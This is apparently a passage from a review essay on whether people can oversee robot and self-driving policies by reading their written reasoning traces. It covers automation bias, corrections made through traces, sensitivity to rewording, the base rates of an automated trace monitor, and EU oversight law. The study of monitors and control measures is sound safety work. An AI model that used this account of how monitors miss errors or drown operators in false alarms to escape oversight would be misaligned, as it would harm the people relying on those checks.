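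In the low-transparency condition, the display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the high-transparency condition, it also showed how the Recommender scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it used. When the Recommender left out a factor, that factor's symbol appeared on the map but not in the explanation. Students could find the error by noticing this omission, much as an operator would have to notice that the cloth is missing from a trace.

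In the first experiment, students accepted correct advice 92% of the time with the fuller explanation and 88% with the shorter one. The fuller explanation did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. The second experiment had the same pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled both experiments with four of their earlier studies. Across all six, fuller explanations made people more accurate overall, faster and more trusting, and lowered their perceived workload. But the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct advice more often, and people also became more inclined to agree with the computer in general.

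This result is discouraging for oversight, since an operator's main job is to catch wrong decisions. The participants were students with a few hours' practice, and trained operators may do better. But the students had far more time than a driver has and earned a bonus for good choices. Giving people control over the display didn't help either. When students could choose, they asked for the fuller explanation on only 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 never asked for it.

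Another remedy is to display how confident the machine is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this on the same type of task and found that it did not make people's use of the advice more accurate.

Explanations in ordinary language can also sound right when they are wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can make people more likely to accept recommendations, whether correct or incorrect, and less willing to ask follow-up questions.

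In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a household healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot whether it communicated with low or high transparency, most often because they assumed the person had misremembered or overlooked something. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found a correlation of 0.949 between people's trust in a robot and their satisfaction with its explanations, but neither rating measures whether the explanations were true.

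There is also evidence that people do react to false explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), participants judged a self-driving car in scenarios where its explanations were accurate or contained errors. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that their willingness to rely on the car, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 3.65 with accurate explanations, 2.43 with a low level of error and 1.60 with a high level. The results probably differ from those of the other studies because these participants could more easily compare the explanations with the situation. But their confidence in the car's driving also fell, although the driving was the same. An operator who reacts this way might take control from a car that is driving well but giving wrong explanations.

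This suggests that a readout should be easy to check. *Is That Clear?* reports that people reject more wrong answers from language models when the answers come with sources. A robot's closest equivalent to a source is the part of the camera image that its sentence refers to. Embodied Chain-of-Thought already writes the position of each object as a box in the image. In one failure, the policy had to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer. Its trace had labeled the hammer "screwdriver", and an operator who saw that labeled box drawn on the image could have noticed the mistake without reading a paragraph of text.

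### Correcting a robot with a sentence

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from the same project, reports the best-known test of human corrections. The test used a real robot arm on the tasks it did worst, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an unfamiliar object. Without help, the arm succeeded 32% of the time. A person could then interrupt each run once with a correction, such as "release the mushroom now!" or "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning trace to fit the comment, and the policy acted on the corrected trace for the next five steps. With these corrections, the arm succeeded 80% of the time.

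OpenVLA and RT-2-X, two policies that write no trace, also received one correction per run, which ChatGPT worked into their instructions. They improved less, which supports the idea that a trace is a useful place to make a correction, although the policies also differed in other ways.

The 48-point gain is good evidence for the second half of the fifth premise, that a correction can have the intended effect, but little evidence about whether an operator can make it in time. The person could watch the arm go wrong, knew what it should have done and chose when to interrupt, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone foresaw a failure by reading. The arm also held the mushroom over the wrong spot while ChatGPT wrote, which left time for a correction that an operator might not have if a pan were sliding off a burner.

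Earlier systems combined language with manual control. In *LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021), ten people typed an instruction to a robot arm and then guided it with a joystick. The instruction changed what the joystick did. After "grab the cereal bowl", one direction might move the gripper closer to the bowl and the other might tilt it for the grasp. People completed more parts of the tasks this way than with a conventional joystick or with words alone, although many still failed to finish the whole task. The joystick also lets the person control the robot without relying on it to interpret a new sentence correctly.

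Correcting an instruction may not be enough once the robot has started. *RoboThink* (2026) considers a user who changes their mind partway through a task and says "the milk, not the butter". It reports that the policy can follow the corrected instruction only from familiar states. If the training recordings for "fetch the milk" all start with an empty gripper, the policy has no example of putting the butter down first. *RoboThink* has a separate reasoning model watch the robot and send it guidance every few action chunks. This model can correct errors in the movement as well as the instruction.

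Telling a robot not to move is harder still. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) gave six policies empty, meaningless or impossible instructions in the simulated scene that includes the stove. Adding the words "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. A separate check stopped five of the six on inputs that contained no task, by holding the robot still whenever the policy's first planned movements were almost the same as for an empty instruction. The experiment didn't test an operator who writes "stop" halfway through a movement, but it is a strong reason to give that operator a stop button that bypasses the policy.

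### The same request in different words

Operators don't all use the words in a robot's training data, and small changes in wording sometimes had large effects in Cui's simulations. Changing "stove" to "hot plate" cut π0.5's success from 100% to 2%. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success by 56 points. With π0, an older policy, changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. Adding "purple" before "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so an operator can't learn a simple rule such as "always give the colour".

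These are the most extreme cases from a search through many pairs of phrases, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. Cui's survey is a better guide to everyday use. Cui showed people videos of twelve tasks and asked them to request each one in their own words. π0 succeeded on 23.0% of attempts with those requests and 36.1% with the benchmark's wording. The 36.1% figure comes from only one phrase per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

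Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured a larger loss in OpenVLA, which dropped from 85.6% to 47.6% when a paraphrase replaced the exact training instruction. Some paraphrases may have changed the task slightly, but the loss was about as large when those were excluded. Stronger policies lost less.

A reworded correction can also appear to work at first and then fail. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) studied one policy that had to pick up whichever of two bowls a single word specified. Given an unfamiliar synonym for that word, the policy could use the synonym's meaning to move the arm to the right bowl but still not finish the task. An operator who saw the arm move toward the right bowl might stop watching too early.

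Both teams found ways to reduce the problem. Li and colleagues gave OpenVLA about an hour of extra training on paraphrased instructions, which removed the loss even for wordings it hadn't trained on. The same amount of extra training on the original wording left a loss of 32 points. Cui used two language models without retraining the policy. Based on which phrases had worked, one model wrote 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish", and the other rewrote each instruction to follow them. On tasks from π0.5's training, this raised success from 93.6% to 97.8%. A language model had written the 200 test phrases. About nine of them used "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner", and changing the word to "stove" raised success on those phrases by 45 points.

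The rewriting takes about 4 to 20 seconds, depending on the model, which is acceptable before a task starts but too slow during a movement. It also adds another model's interpretation between the operator and the robot, so the operator should see the rewritten sentence. ChatGPT may have had a similar role in the Embodied Chain-of-Thought experiment, since it converted people's casual comments into the policy's usual text format. If so, the rise to 80% depended on that conversion as well as on the person.

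### A machine that reads for the operator

A program can read every trace without getting tired. TRUST, the method that Karnik and colleagues also used to steer what a policy writes, can work as a monitor that raises an alarm when a trace is probably wrong. On 730 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, it flagged 86.4% of the wrong ones and 10.3% of the right ones. How useful the alarms are also depends on the share of traces that are wrong, $w$:

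$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.864\,w}{0.864\,w + 0.103\,(1-w)}$$

In this test, 24.1% of the traces were wrong, so about 73% of alarms were correct. In a better policy, errors would be rarer. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right, which still leaves 100 mistakes. If the robot wrote one trace per movement and 1% of the traces were wrong, a monitor with TRUST's error rates would give these results:

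| Per 10,000 traces | 24.1% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong traces caught | 2,082 | 86 |
| Wrong traces missed | 328 | 14 |
| False alarms | 782 | 1,020 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 73% | 8% |

With the better policy, more than nine in ten alarms are false. Reading a 15-word sentence for each alarm would take about 70 minutes a day, not counting the time to look at the scene. People who get that many false alarms may well start to ignore alarms, including the 86 that are correct.

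The lower error rate is probably closer to the rate in ordinary driving, because Karnik and colleagues kept only scenes with contradictory traces, which should contain more errors than usual. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same, but the monitor might raise fewer false alarms on easier scenes. If 1% of traces are wrong and the monitor still catches 86.4% of them, it would have to flag only about 0.9% of the right traces for half of its alarms to be correct.

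A second monitor could help if the operator got an alarm only when both monitors flagged a trace. If the two had the same error rates and made mistakes independently, about 42% of alarms would be correct, but the pair would catch only 75% of the wrong traces. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, because both models receive the same image and text. Steam that hides a hand from one also hides it from the other.

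The 86.4% figure also depends on which model judges the traces. It comes from comparing TRUST with Claude Opus 5's verdicts. On 100 of the scenes, TRUST caught 71.2% of the traces that GPT-5.6 Sol judged wrong. No human verdict establishes which model was more accurate.

An alarm that correctly flags a wrong trace isn't always a reason to intervene. In the robot-arm test, 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's traces were wrong, but the arm completed 78.9% of its tasks. An operator who stopped it at every wrong trace would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed. The arm can also act differently from what a correct trace describes, and a monitor that checks only the image and the text would miss that.

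A machine can also respond faster than the operator, for instance by slowing the robot down or having it write a new trace. A thousand short pauses a day may be acceptable for a kitchen arm, but a car that brakes for every false alarm endangers the drivers behind it.

### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems the Act classes as high-risk while those systems are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

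These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Whether Article 14 covers a particular robot depends on how the Act and those laws classify it. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules.

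The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring a readout. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must communicate their planned actions, such as what they are going to do and why, to operators in a comprehensible way. Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to dangerous situations and lets the supervisor stop the machine.

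A text readout could help a manufacturer meet the duties to explain planned actions and make output interpretable. It wouldn't meet the duty to provide a way of stopping the machine, because a policy may still produce movement after a written order to stay still. It also wouldn't address automation bias, and experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation could make this bias worse.

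The phrase "what it is going to do and why" sets two requirements that need different evidence. A robot's text meets the first if it matches the robot's movements, however the policy computes them, and ORION's stated intentions usually did. Explaining why requires text that is faithful to that computation, which has to be checked with experiments that edit the trace. Neither law prescribes such a test for written traces.
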